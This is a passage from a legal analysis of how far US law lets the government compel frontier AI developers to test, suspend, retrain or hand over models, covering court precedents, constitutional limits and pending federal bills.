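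Kavanaugh repeated the argument in his tariff dissent, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) describes his position as the stronger one. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett rejected the argument for tariffs but accepted that Congress may intend to give the President flexibility in many other security matters. The other three justices in the majority did not use the doctrine, so the Court has no majority for or against a general exception.

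Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, finds another disagreement among the three justices who applied the doctrine. Gorsuch's approach depends on whether the President would have any constitutional power over the subject without the statute. Barrett treats the doctrine as part of reading a statute in context, which makes her vote harder to predict. Kavanaugh called a test based on the President's independent powers "novel and jurisprudentially chaotic", because judges have never agreed on what those powers are.

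Del Terzo argues that under Gorsuch's approach, export controls on civilian technology are vulnerable to legal challenge because the President has no inherent power to stop a company from selling its products abroad. Controls on military technology are safer because the President commands the armed forces. A frontier model is both a civilian product and a possible weapon, so a developer could liken it to civilian technology and the government to military technology.

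A rule about what Americans may sell to each other is much harder to fit within any exception. Kavanaugh himself wrote that the doctrine applies "in the domestic sphere", and he voted against the vaccine mandate and the student loan plan even though the government defended both as emergency responses. The Court also treated the seizure of the steel mills as a domestic matter, although the mills supplied an army at war. A national security exception would therefore be more useful to the Pentagon, if it wanted a less restricted model for its own operations, than to an agency that wanted stricter safeguards on a public model.

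### Whether the facts justify the order

The oldest case in the government's favor concerns Jacob Mott, a New York farmer who ignored a call to serve in the militia during the War of 1812. The Militia Act of 1795 let the President call out the militia when the country was invaded or in imminent danger of invasion. In Martin v. Mott (1827), the Supreme Court held that the decision about whether the danger existed "belongs exclusively to the President" (quoted in Reason, 2025). Justice Joseph Story worried that an army could not function if each soldier waited for proof before obeying, but a software company deciding whether to release a product is in a very different position from a soldier.

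In Trump v. Hawaii (2018), the Court voted 5–4 to uphold restrictions on travelers from several mostly Muslim countries. The statute let the President bar foreigners whose entry he found "detrimental to the interests of the United States". Roberts thought this language gave the President so much discretion that judges should not scrutinize the evidence behind his finding. But Trump had published a detailed explanation based on a worldwide review, and the case concerned foreigners entering the country. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic lacked both advantages, since it gave no explanation and ended up cutting off Americans.

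In Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), the Navy had denied a security clearance to Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine base, and he lost his job. The Supreme Court held that an employment board could not second-guess the Navy's prediction that he might be a security risk. It said that courts are reluctant to intrude in military and security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". A Defense Secretary could rely on Egan when deciding which AI company may handle classified data. Egan is less useful when the government wants a company's secrets, because the case concerned the government's control over its own secrets.

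In two other cases, Congress supported the government's position. In Rostker v. Goldberg (1981), the Court upheld male-only draft registration. It deferred to Congress, which had held hearings and refused President Carter's request to register women too, though the case is sometimes cited as an example of deference to the President. In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), the Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve disputes peacefully. It accepted the shared judgment of Congress and the executive that such training could free up resources for violence, and said that officials cannot always have hard proof of a future threat. Chief Justice Roberts added that security concerns do not justify the "abdication of the judicial role".

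*Humanitarian Law Project* could help the government because most dangers from AI are also predicted. For example, nobody can prove before a model's release that it will help someone attack a hospital. But Congress had banned the training at issue in *Humanitarian Law Project*, and no statute bans releasing an untested model.

Government lawyers often cite *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936) for more than the Court decided. The company had sold machine guns to Bolivia despite an embargo that Roosevelt imposed under a resolution of Congress. Justice George Sutherland upheld the resolution and also called the President the "sole organ" of the nation in foreign relations. Jackson pointed out in the steel case that Roosevelt had acted with Congress's permission, so Sutherland's broader remarks were not binding. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Court held that the President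 alone decides which country's sovereignty over Jerusalem to recognize, but it declined to read *Curtiss-Wright* as granting a general power over foreign affairs. Sutherland himself thought the same discretion would be improper in domestic affairs.

### The National Guard cases

In 2025 the courts had to apply these old precedents to a President acting inside the country. Trump called the National Guard into federal service in Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago after protests against immigration enforcement. He relied on 10 U.S.C. 12406, which allows this when there is an invasion or rebellion, or the danger of either, or when the President cannot enforce federal law with the "regular forces".

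In the California case, the government argued that courts could not review President Trump's decision. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025) but let him keep control of the troops while the case continued. Relying on *Mott*, the judges deferred heavily to his view of the facts and asked only whether he had a "colorable basis" for it. They found that he did, because protesters had thrown concrete and a Molotov cocktail and had rammed a federal building's garage gate with dumpsters.

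The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) criticizes this standard. The judges had admitted that the statute does not make the President the sole judge of whether its conditions are met, and that without the old precedents they might have reviewed his findings like other official findings. The criticism is fair, since Mott involved a foreign invasion and a soldier who disobeyed orders. But the panel did look at a lot of evidence.

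Another Ninth Circuit panel applied the standard more loosely to Portland, where there was less unrest. In *State of Oregon v. Trump* (2025), it accepted Trump's assessment as "within a range of honest judgment", partly because of protests over the whole summer. The full court soon vacated that decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case.

April Perry, the district judge in Chicago, found "no credible evidence" of a danger of rebellion, according to WTTW News' *Supreme Court Upholds Block of Trump’s National Guard Deployment*. Trump took the case to the Supreme Court and lost for a different reason. In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), the majority concluded that "regular forces" probably means the military, not civilian officers. To deploy the National Guard, the President therefore had to be unable to execute the laws with soldiers in a situation where soldiers could lawfully execute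 them. The government had not identified any law that let soldiers do so in Illinois. The Court did not say whether judges may review a President's findings of fact. Kavanaugh agreed with the result but thought Trump would have "great discretion" once he made the right finding, and he cited Egan.

The Chicago case is the most useful of the three for an AI developer because the Supreme Court ruled against the government based on the meaning of two words. It did not need to decide whether Perry was entitled to contradict the President about what was happening in her own city. A developer will rarely know more than the National Security Agency about foreign hackers, but it can argue about the meaning of "allocate" or "export" on equal terms.

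### Whether a court may review the order

In Dalton v. Specter (1994), Senator Arlen Specter and others tried to stop the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, arguing that officials had violated the procedures in the base-closure statute. The Supreme Court refused to review President George H. W. Bush's decision to approve the closures, because the statute left that decision to the President's discretion. It also held that a President who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. President Truman had violated the Constitution when he seized the steel mills, but he had claimed no statutory authority for the seizure.

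Under Dalton, the government can argue that a court must dismiss a case if Congress left the decision to the President. If that argument succeeds, the government wins without having to defend its reading of the statute. But a claim that the President used a power badly is different from a claim that he never had it. The D.C. Circuit relied on that distinction when it struck down Clinton's order on striking workers in 1996, and the Supreme Court decided the tariff case without treating Dalton as an obstacle.

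A company usually sues the officials who carry out an order, not the President. If those officials work for an agency, the Administrative Procedure Act normally lets the company argue that they acted arbitrarily, unless Congress has removed that option. Congress removed it for export controls. For regulations under the Defense Production Act, Congress replaced the usual rulemaking procedures with a separate comment period but kept the usual provisions on judicial review.

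Where that Act does not help, a company can still claim that officials acted "ultra vires" (beyond their legal power). The Supreme Court made such claims harder in Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas (2025). It required a challenger to show that the agency had exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition in a statute, and compared the claim to a "Hail Mary pass". A developer might struggle to name a specific prohibition, since no law forbids officials to test AI models. But no law specifically forbade tariffs under IEEPA either, and in the National Guard cases the courts reviewed whether the President had met the conditions in the statute.

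Congress can bar judicial review more completely when it wants to. Section 721 of the Defense Production Act lets the President block foreign takeovers of American companies, and Del Terzo notes that it expressly bars courts from reviewing his decisions and security findings. The D.C. Circuit still held in 2014 that a Chinese-owned company could demand a fair procedure. The Act has no similar provision for priority orders, allocations or demands for information. If the government argued that courts already had no power to review the President's decisions, it would have to explain why Congress needed to write the express bar in section 721.

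### A 30-day testing order

Suppose the President declares no emergency but orders every frontier developer to give the Commerce Department's testers 30 days of access to a model before releasing it. He cites the Defense Production Act and finds the order appropriate to protect power grids and hospitals from AI-assisted hackers. The order requires the developer both to give the testers access and to delay the release until the 30 days have ended.

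The government's best argument about the Act's meaning relies on a different part of the Act for each demand. The inspection power in section 705 could cover access, and the President's Title I power to set conditions when allocating services could cover the wait. The word "appropriate" shows that Congress wanted the President to use his judgment.

The developer would answer that neither part is about approving products. Ball and Frazier describe Title VII, which contains section 705, as a "potpourri" of provisions that help officials administer the rest of the Act. When Congress wants the government to check a product before it is sold, it says so, as it did for new drugs and aircraft designs. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, use those systems as models for licensing AI. They conclude that the major questions doctrine would require Congress to pass a new law for licensing, and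 their conclusion carries more weight because they favor licensing.

The executive branch's record would also weaken its case. Biden asked only for test results under section 705, and Trump's June 2026 order made access voluntary. A court that gives weight to consistent readings of a statute would have little reason to defer.

If the court considered the major questions doctrine, the government would argue that a month's delay for a handful of companies is trivial compared with worldwide tariffs. That is a reasonable point about this order, but courts also look at the power the government claims. The government's reading would let a later President require 300 days, or end the wait only for developers that had accepted the Pentagon's terms. The developer might not need the doctrine, since the ordinary meaning of "allocate" already favors its case.

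The 30-day wait is the weakest part of the order because it is neither an inspection nor a way to divide up a scarce supply. If the judges struck down the wait but upheld the access requirement, the developer could release its model on the first day of testing.

The government has the stronger case on the facts. It could cite Britain's finding that Mythos can attack a corporate network, add classified evidence about foreign hackers, and argue that officials need to test a model to learn how dangerous it is. A judge who followed *Newsom* would ask only whether the President had a colorable basis for his finding, and these points would easily meet that standard.

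The developer's best reply is that the order covers "any release", including a small update that makes a model cheaper to run or a new model with no more hacking ability than those already on sale. The President could fix this by limiting the order to models above a tested level of ability, as his June order does. The developer could also argue that compulsion is unnecessary because the leading companies already allow testing. That argument has limited force while the Act says "necessary or appropriate", but it would be much stronger if Congress deleted "or appropriate", as the House committee's bill proposes.

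If the Pentagon used the same Act to demand a model without safeguards, judges would probably defer even more on the facts, because commanders know what they need in a war. But judges would have no more reason to accept the Pentagon's reading of the Act.

The government would cite Dalton to argue that courts cannot review a testing order because Congress left the judgment of what is "appropriate" to the President. The developer would answer that it is challenging the President's claim that the Act allows testing orders at all, not his judgment, and that it can sue the Commerce officials who would enforce one. The developer should win this point, though the court may well refuse to question the President's finding that testing serves national defense. The developer could also disobey the order and raise the same argument as a defense, but its executives would risk prison if the argument failed.

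A successful legal challenge might still take too long. In the California case, a judge ruled against Trump five days after his first order, but the Ninth Circuit put that ruling on hold within hours. The Supreme Court did not rule in the Illinois case until 80 days after Trump called up the troops there, although lower courts had blocked their deployment in the meantime. Thirty days of testing would probably end before any court reached a final decision, so the early rulings would matter most.

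At that stage judges also weigh the harm to each side. A month's lost sales may look small beside an attack on a hospital, so a court might let the testing go ahead while it considers the law. The developer would have a better chance of stopping an order to hand over its weights, because a court cannot make government staff forget what they have learned from the weights.

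## Constitutional rights that limit a lawful order

The 30-day testing order probably fails because Congress never authorized it. If Congress did, the developer could still object that the order violated its constitutional rights. The First Amendment protects a company's speech, the Fourth protects it from unreasonable searches, and the Fifth entitles it to fair procedure and to payment for property the government takes. (A company has no right against self-incrimination, so it cannot withhold a test result because the result might expose it to prosecution.)

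### Whether code and weights are speech

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of his encryption method, Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an arms export license. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The panel reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. It did not extend the ruling to object code, which is written for machines. The court later withdrew the opinion so more judges could rehear the case, but the government then relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place.

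In Junger v. Daley (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges must also consider what the code does when someone runs it. A year later, the Second Circuit upheld an order that barred a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

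Mark and Scher apply these cases to AI. They think the First Amendment likely protects training algorithms, which engineers write in readable languages and discuss with each other, but likely does not protect model weights, which they compare to object code.

That seems right about the file itself, but a ban on releasing weights could still violate the First Amendment, which also protects the means people use to speak. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink newspapers used, although ink by itself expresses nothing. Barthold (2026) adds in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source. The Court relied on that right in 1965, when it struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

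### Training choices and model output

Barthold also argues that a developer makes protected editorial choices when it selects training data, sets a model's goals and designs its safeguards. He relies on Moody v. NetChoice (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that a company expresses itself when it compiles a feed under its own content standards.

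The majority in *Moody* did not decide whether the First Amendment also protects feeds that respond only to what users do online. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, doubted that a company is necessarily speaking when it leaves an AI tool to decide which posts are hateful. In August 2026, Judge Edward Davila read *Moody* narrowly when he refused to block a California law on addictive feeds for minors. He compared the feeds to a mirror of users' own interests, according to Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*.

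Moody probably protects a developer's safeguards more than any other part of a model. Anthropic wrote down what Claude should refuse and trained it accordingly, much as Facebook writes and enforces rules on hate speech. But most of a model's habits emerge from an enormous amount of text, so nobody at the developer chooses them one by one.

Courts have not yet decided whether AI output is speech. A federal court in Florida was the first to face the question, in a lawsuit by the mother of a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The judge was "not prepared" to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's words were speech, and the case later settled. Lyons (2026), who recounts the case in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, thinks many outputs are protected.

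OpenAI has raised the First Amendment in another Florida case, in which a widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University shooting that killed her husband (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Even if the court treats the output as speech, OpenAI could lose. In 1997 the Fourth Circuit allowed a lawsuit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But that publisher had conceded, for purposes of the case, that it meant to help criminals, and no AI developer is likely to concede that.

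### A ban on releasing weights

In TikTok v. Garland (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American market of about 170 million users. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied and used intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Without relying on the classified evidence the government had offered, they accepted Congress's judgment that China might use the app to collect Americans' data.

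A ban on releasing weights would have a good chance of passing that test if it covered only models that had shown dangerous abilities. The developer could still offer the model through its own servers, with safeguards, so the public would lose less than TikTok's users stood to lose.

The developer would answer that China's data collection was unrelated to what TikTok's users said, whereas a model that can explain how to culture a pathogen is dangerous because of the content of its answers. If a court agreed, it would apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government would have an easier time defending limits on a model that breaks into networks, because the harm comes from running its code, as with the DVD program. It might defend even the biological ban by citing *Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Supreme Court applied a demanding test and upheld the ban on teaching terrorist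 groups.

A licensing system would need procedural safeguards as well as a good reason. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, to go to court themselves if they wanted to ban a film, and to leave the final decision to a judge who would rule promptly. Mark and Scher expect a licensing system for AI models to survive if Congress includes similar safeguards. A 30-day review that ended in automatic approval would come much closer to meeting the Freedman requirements than a suspension that lasted until officials were satisfied.

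Officials would find it much harder to stop researchers from publishing their methods. Mark and Scher think the government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. In 1979 a federal judge did block the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

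### An order to retrain

Rozenshtein notes that if training choices are editorial, an order to strip Claude's safeguards would compel Anthropic to express values it rejects. Anthropic could cite 303 Creative v. Elenis (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a designer to make wedding websites for same-sex couples. The government would cite Rumsfeld v. FAIR (2006), in which the Court unanimously held that law schools do not express support for the military when Congress makes them host its recruiters.

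The government has the better argument for a copy that only the Pentagon uses, because everyone who saw that copy's answers would know why it had stopped refusing requests. In the Colorado case, the state had also agreed that the websites were expressive, and the Pentagon would not concede that about a targeting system.

Some of what a frontier AI model does is not speech on any view. *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?*, published by the free speech advocacy group FIRE, discusses a 1968 case in which the Supreme Court upheld David O'Brien's conviction for burning his draft card in protest. The law punished him for destroying the card, whatever message he meant to send. On that reasoning, the government can more easily regulate a model that fires a weapon or breaks into a network than one that only answers questions.

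The First Amendment is a much greater obstacle to changing the version everyone else uses. An order requiring a public chatbot to praise the President, or to treat two political positions as equally sound, would almost certainly fail. In Moody, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a state may correct the balance of opinion on private platforms. Trump's neutrality standards avoid this problem only because they are limited to models the government buys.

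Orders to add safeguards also restrict speech, and California's Adam's Law will probably test how far they can go. It will require companion chatbots to take reasonable measures against encouraging minors to kill themselves or use drugs, and to avoid "excessive praise or flattery". Its main requirements take effect on July 1, 2027. FIRE's *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem* objects that nobody knows how much praise is excessive, and notes that in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The objection is persuasive about flattery but much less so about encouraging a child's suicide. For a frontier model, a court would more readily uphold an order to refuse step-by-step help with a biological weapon than an order to avoid "harmful" answers.

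### Compelled reports

When the government requires a company to publish information, it compels speech, and the outcome of a legal challenge often depends on which test the court applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three. Strict scrutiny is the default. Commercial speech usually gets intermediate scrutiny under *Central Hudson* (1980). Some factual disclosures get a more lenient test under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which lets the government require a disclosure that is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. In that case, Ohio had disciplined a lawyer whose advertising said that clients who lost would owe no fees but did not mention that they might owe court costs.

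In NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply Zauderer to a California law that made some anti-abortion pregnancy centers post notices about state services that included abortion. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech, misinformation and other contested subjects. The judges suggested that California could require a company to publish its existing policies, but not to discuss those subjects in categories the state had chosen.

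The same court is now considering an AI law, California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post a summary of the data they used to train their models. Elon Musk's xAI sued, and on March 4, 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He thought the summaries were commercial speech because they help consumers compare models, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his warning that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning in the end. The appeal judges seemed skeptical of xAI at the November 18 hearing, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

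In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires drugmakers to report their costs and profits on some drugs after large price increases, and to explain the increases. It did so partly because Oregon publishes the reports itself and does not make companies deliver the state's message to their customers. The judges also warned that reviewing such laws more strictly would endanger familiar disclosure duties, such as the public tax form on which charities describe their work.

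That decision may not last. On June 22, 2026, the Supreme Court asked the federal government whether to hear the drugmakers' appeal (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). xAI (2026) filed a brief criticizing the Ninth Circuit's reasoning.

Requiring a confidential report to the Commerce Department burdens speech less than any of these laws, because the public never sees the report. But a report on whether a model can help build a pathogen doesn't help consumers choose a chatbot, so the government might have trouble arguing that it is commercial speech. The government would probably win anyway if it asked only for facts, such as test results and the amount of computing used. Questions about a model's effect on democracy would be open to the argument that succeeded in X Corp.

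### Inspections and testing

To enter a company's data center or probe its unreleased model, the government needs the company's consent, a warrant or an exception to the warrant requirement. It needs none of these to buy an ordinary subscription and ask a public chatbot questions, because that is not a search.

An inspection warrant is easier to get than a criminal search warrant. Officials need only a reasonable plan for choosing whom to inspect, not evidence that the particular company broke the law. Even so, the Supreme Court has required warrants to inspect most workplaces. In 1978 it sided with Bill Barlow, whose plumbing and electrical business in Idaho had turned away a federal safety inspector who had no warrant.

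An exception to the warrant requirement covers closely regulated industries. In New York v. Burger (1987), police inspected a Brooklyn auto junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Supreme Court upheld the search because the state had a substantial interest in stopping car theft, surprise inspections were necessary to serve that interest, and the statute limited when, where and what officers could inspect.

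In Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Court refused to extend that exception to hotels, which had to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand or face a criminal charge. Justice Sotomayor counted only four industries the Court had ever treated as closely regulated: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Hotels did not qualify because nothing about running one poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". The owners therefore had the right to have a neutral official review a demand before they faced punishment for refusing it.

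A frontier developer would have trouble claiming that its work poses as little risk as running a hotel, since Anthropic itself held back a model as too dangerous. An industry also doesn't need a long history of regulation to be subject to warrantless inspections. The Court said in 1981 that requiring one would have exempted nuclear power in its early years. The industry must be comprehensively regulated, however, and federal law has no comprehensive set of rules for frontier AI. A statute that merely authorized surprise visits would probably not be enough. If Congress also set detailed safety standards, licensed developers and limited what inspectors could examine, the government would have a good argument that AI is the fifth industry open to warrantless inspection.

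In most cases the government wouldn't need the emergency exception, because it could subpoena access to the model and let the developer challenge the subpoena before a judge. The developer could ask the judge to narrow an open-ended demand, especially one that exposed customers' conversations. If a model were attacking a hospital, officials could act without waiting for a judge.

### Trade secrets and the right to payment

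Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency its safety research to get permission to sell pesticides. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the agency's disclosing them or using them to help a competitor could amount to taking that property. But the company was entitled to payment only for data it had marked as secret and submitted between 1972 and 1978, when federal law promised confidentiality. After 1978, the law warned companies that the agency might disclose their data, and Monsanto accepted that risk in exchange for permission to sell.

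Congress could apply the same approach to AI by requiring every developer to deposit a copy of its weights before release. The developer would rely on Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), which concerned a program that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop. The government had argued that growers accepted this as a condition of selling raisins. Chief Justice Roberts answered that selling ordinary food is not a special government benefit, and he distinguished Monsanto because raisins, unlike the pesticides in that case, are not dangerous.

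A hacking-capable model looks more like a pesticide than a raisin, so Congress could probably require safety data before release and perhaps a secure copy for testing. Requiring a free copy for the Pentagon's own operations would be much harder to justify as a condition of selling to the public. Congress would also have more trouble with models released before the law existed. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* notes that California's AB 2013 covers such models, but Judge Bernal rejected xAI's property claim at that stage because the company had described its secrets too vaguely. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted the summaries the law required.

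Requiring developers to give testers access may also raise a takings problem. In Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid (2021), the Court held that California took property when it let union organizers enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The majority said that health and safety inspections required as a condition of a license are generally not takings if they relate to the reason for the license. Remote testing for dangerous abilities would probably fall under that exception. A developer would have a stronger claim if the government demanded the use of thousands of its chips for a month without paying.

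Courts will not normally block an authorized taking when the owner can sue for compensation afterward. The developer would hand over its weights first and seek compensation in the Court of Federal Claims later.

### What copied weights would cost

The wartime cases show what an owner can recover for a seized business. The Army ran the Kimball Laundry in Omaha from 1942 to 1946 and offered rent for the plant, but the company's customers had gone elsewhere. In 1949 the Supreme Court held that the government also had to pay for the temporary loss of that business. Two years later, in United States v. Pewee Coal Co., it required the government to pay $2,241.26 for losses from a wage increase ordered while federal officials controlled a coal mine. A developer whose data center the government seized could make similar claims for customers who switched to a competitor and for any losses that federal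 managers caused.

Copying weights is different because the developer keeps the original and can still sell access to it. Courts normally base compensation on the owner's loss, not the government's gain, and they exclude any price increase caused by the government's own urgent need. If officials copied the weights to a secure computer, tested them for a month and then deleted them, a court might award very little.

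The developer could argue that even a secure government copy makes theft more likely. Suppose a model would earn $5 billion before a better one replaced it, a leak would destroy half of that, and the government's copy raised the chance of a leak by two percentage points. The expected loss would be $50 million. But judges are wary of speculative losses, so the developer might do better to claim a license fee.

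A license fee is also the most sensible measure of the developer's loss if the Pentagon uses the copy for its own work, because the Pentagon would otherwise have paid one. The 2025 contracts, worth up to $200 million each, are a starting point, but they covered access on the developer's terms, and a permanent copy with no limits on use should cost more. Training costs are some evidence of what a competitor would pay for the weights, although an expensive model can lose most of its value within months. If the government published the weights, the developer could claim most of the model's remaining commercial value.

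It might not get that much. In the Oregon case, the Ninth Circuit judged the threat to publish trade secrets under a flexible test that weighs the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. In their appeal, the drugmakers also ask whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can reasonably expect to keep trade secrets at all, according to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*. If they cannot, each new AI law could reduce what the government owes for a developer's secrets.

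### Suspension, notice and a hearing

A developer would probably receive no compensation if the government suspended its model. In 1942 the government closed most American gold mines so that miners and equipment would move to more useful work. The Supreme Court denied the owners compensation in 1958 because the government had stopped them from operating the mines but had not taken possession of them.

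Due process would help a suspended developer more. Courts usually require notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something valuable, but they let it act first in an emergency. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy spoiled poultry before giving the owner a hearing. Officials with evidence that hackers were using a model could likewise suspend it at once. They would then owe the developer an explanation and a prompt hearing. They would probably also have to show the developer the unclassified evidence, as the D.C. Circuit required for a Chinese-owned company in 2014. Commerce's letter about Fable 5 would have fallen well short of these requirements if officials had refused to discuss their reasons afterward.

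For a model that is not yet on sale, the developer's rights depend more on the licensing statute. If officials must approve any model that meets published standards, the developer has a legal claim to approval and can demand a fair procedure, but its claim is much weaker if officials can refuse for any reason. Mark and Scher advise legislators to specify when a developer becomes entitled to approval.

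A rule can also violate due process by being too vague to follow. AB 2013 doesn't define "dataset", but Bernal rejected a vagueness objection to it because the law lists twelve topics for the data summary. An order to make a model "safe", with no tests or thresholds, would be much more vulnerable to that objection.

### The hardest limit on each demand

| Demand | Hardest constitutional limit | Likely effect |
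|---|---|---|
| Information | Free speech, especially if officials ask for opinions or publish the answers | Shapes the order, by confining it to relevant facts |
| Testing access | The rule against unreasonable searches | Shapes the order, by requiring a warrant or a chance for review before punishment |
| Operational access | The right to payment | Prices the order |
| Changes to safeguards | Free speech | Blocks political control of a public model, but probably not narrow limits on weapons help or changes to a military copy |
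| Suspension | Notice and a hearing | Shapes the order, and rarely prices it |
| Weights, data centers or offices | The right to payment | Prices the order |

Officials cannot always avoid these limits by making a demand a condition of something the developer wants, such as funding or a license. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not require groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in order to receive money to fight AIDS. A license that required a developer to train its public model to endorse the government's opinions would face the same objection.

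An official's informal threat can also violate the First Amendment. In National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the NRA sue a New York official for allegedly pressuring insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views on guns. A developer could bring a similar claim if an official threatened its export licenses over what its chatbot says about politics, even without a written order.

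## What legislatures can require by ordinary statute

A law written for frontier AI would avoid most of the problems officials face when they rely on older statutes. Congress could pass one in peacetime under its commerce power. The law would give officials the express authorization that Truman lacked, and clear wording would also satisfy the major questions doctrine. Developers' main remaining arguments would be that the law violated their rights or gave officials too much discretion.

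The argument about discretion rarely succeeds. Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but the Supreme Court has not struck down a federal law for lacking one since 1935. The challengers in the 2025 case about phone fees made this argument and lost. They also objected that the Federal Communications Commission relied on a private company to help run the program, but the Court rejected that objection because the Commission still made the final decisions. That holding should help Congress if it wants private auditors to check AI developers.

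### The nuclear model

The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It ended a government monopoly by letting private companies build and run reactors, but only with a license from a federal commission, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An applicant must submit its designs, and the Commission must find that the plant will give the public "adequate protection". The Commission stations inspectors at working plants, can order changes, and can suspend or revoke a license. If Congress declares a war or national emergency, the Commission can take over a plant, with compensation. One statute therefore covers nearly every kind of demand that officials have made of AI developers. In 1968 a federal appeals court ruled for the Commission, though it called the breadth of the Commission's responsibility "virtually unique".

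Nuclear licensing fits AI imperfectly. A reactor stays in one place and runs on fuel the government can track, while anyone who obtains an AI model's weights can copy them. Engineers have well-tested ways to predict whether a cooling system will hold, but nobody has an equally reliable test for whether a model is safe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took almost four years to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and a frontier model would be obsolete by the end of a review that long.

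The AI bill most like this is S. 2938, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025. The bill would require developers to take part in an Energy Department evaluation program before deploying an advanced system, or pay at least $1 million a day. In Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Daniel Ho of Stanford says testing before release is important but insufficient, and wants developers to report harms afterward.

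### Five federal proposals

In August 2026, senators asked the administration what process and standards it uses to decide that a model is too dangerous to release or keep in service (Office of Sen. Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026)). Five proposals would set that process and those standards by law, in quite different ways.

Two of the five proposals are bills introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a third, the American AI Security Act, on November 10, and MeriTalk describes its terms. The fourth is a draft by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who had published no text by mid-September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters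 report on that draft. The fifth is a private draft that Anthropic has given to members of Congress. The law firm Baker Botts summarizes it in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

| Proposal | Main power | Trigger | Who decides | Role of the courts | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Order a slowdown or shutdown | A "covered incident" has occurred | Homeland Security Secretary | D.C. Circuit can review the order afterward | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order |
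| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce Secretary | Federal district court in Washington can review final orders | $10 million a day per violation; 10 years in prison if willful |
| American AI Security Act | Test a model and hold it until the developer follows recommendations | Release of a covered model, or deployment after a substantial change | National Security Agency (NSA), under Commerce rules | Not reported | Not reported |
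| Senate draft | Block a release | The government judges the model unsafe | Still under negotiation | Developer can sue in federal court | Not reported |
| Anthropic's draft | Block a release or use | Near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 people killed or seriously injured | A federal judge in Washington, if Commerce asks | Judge must approve first | Not reported |

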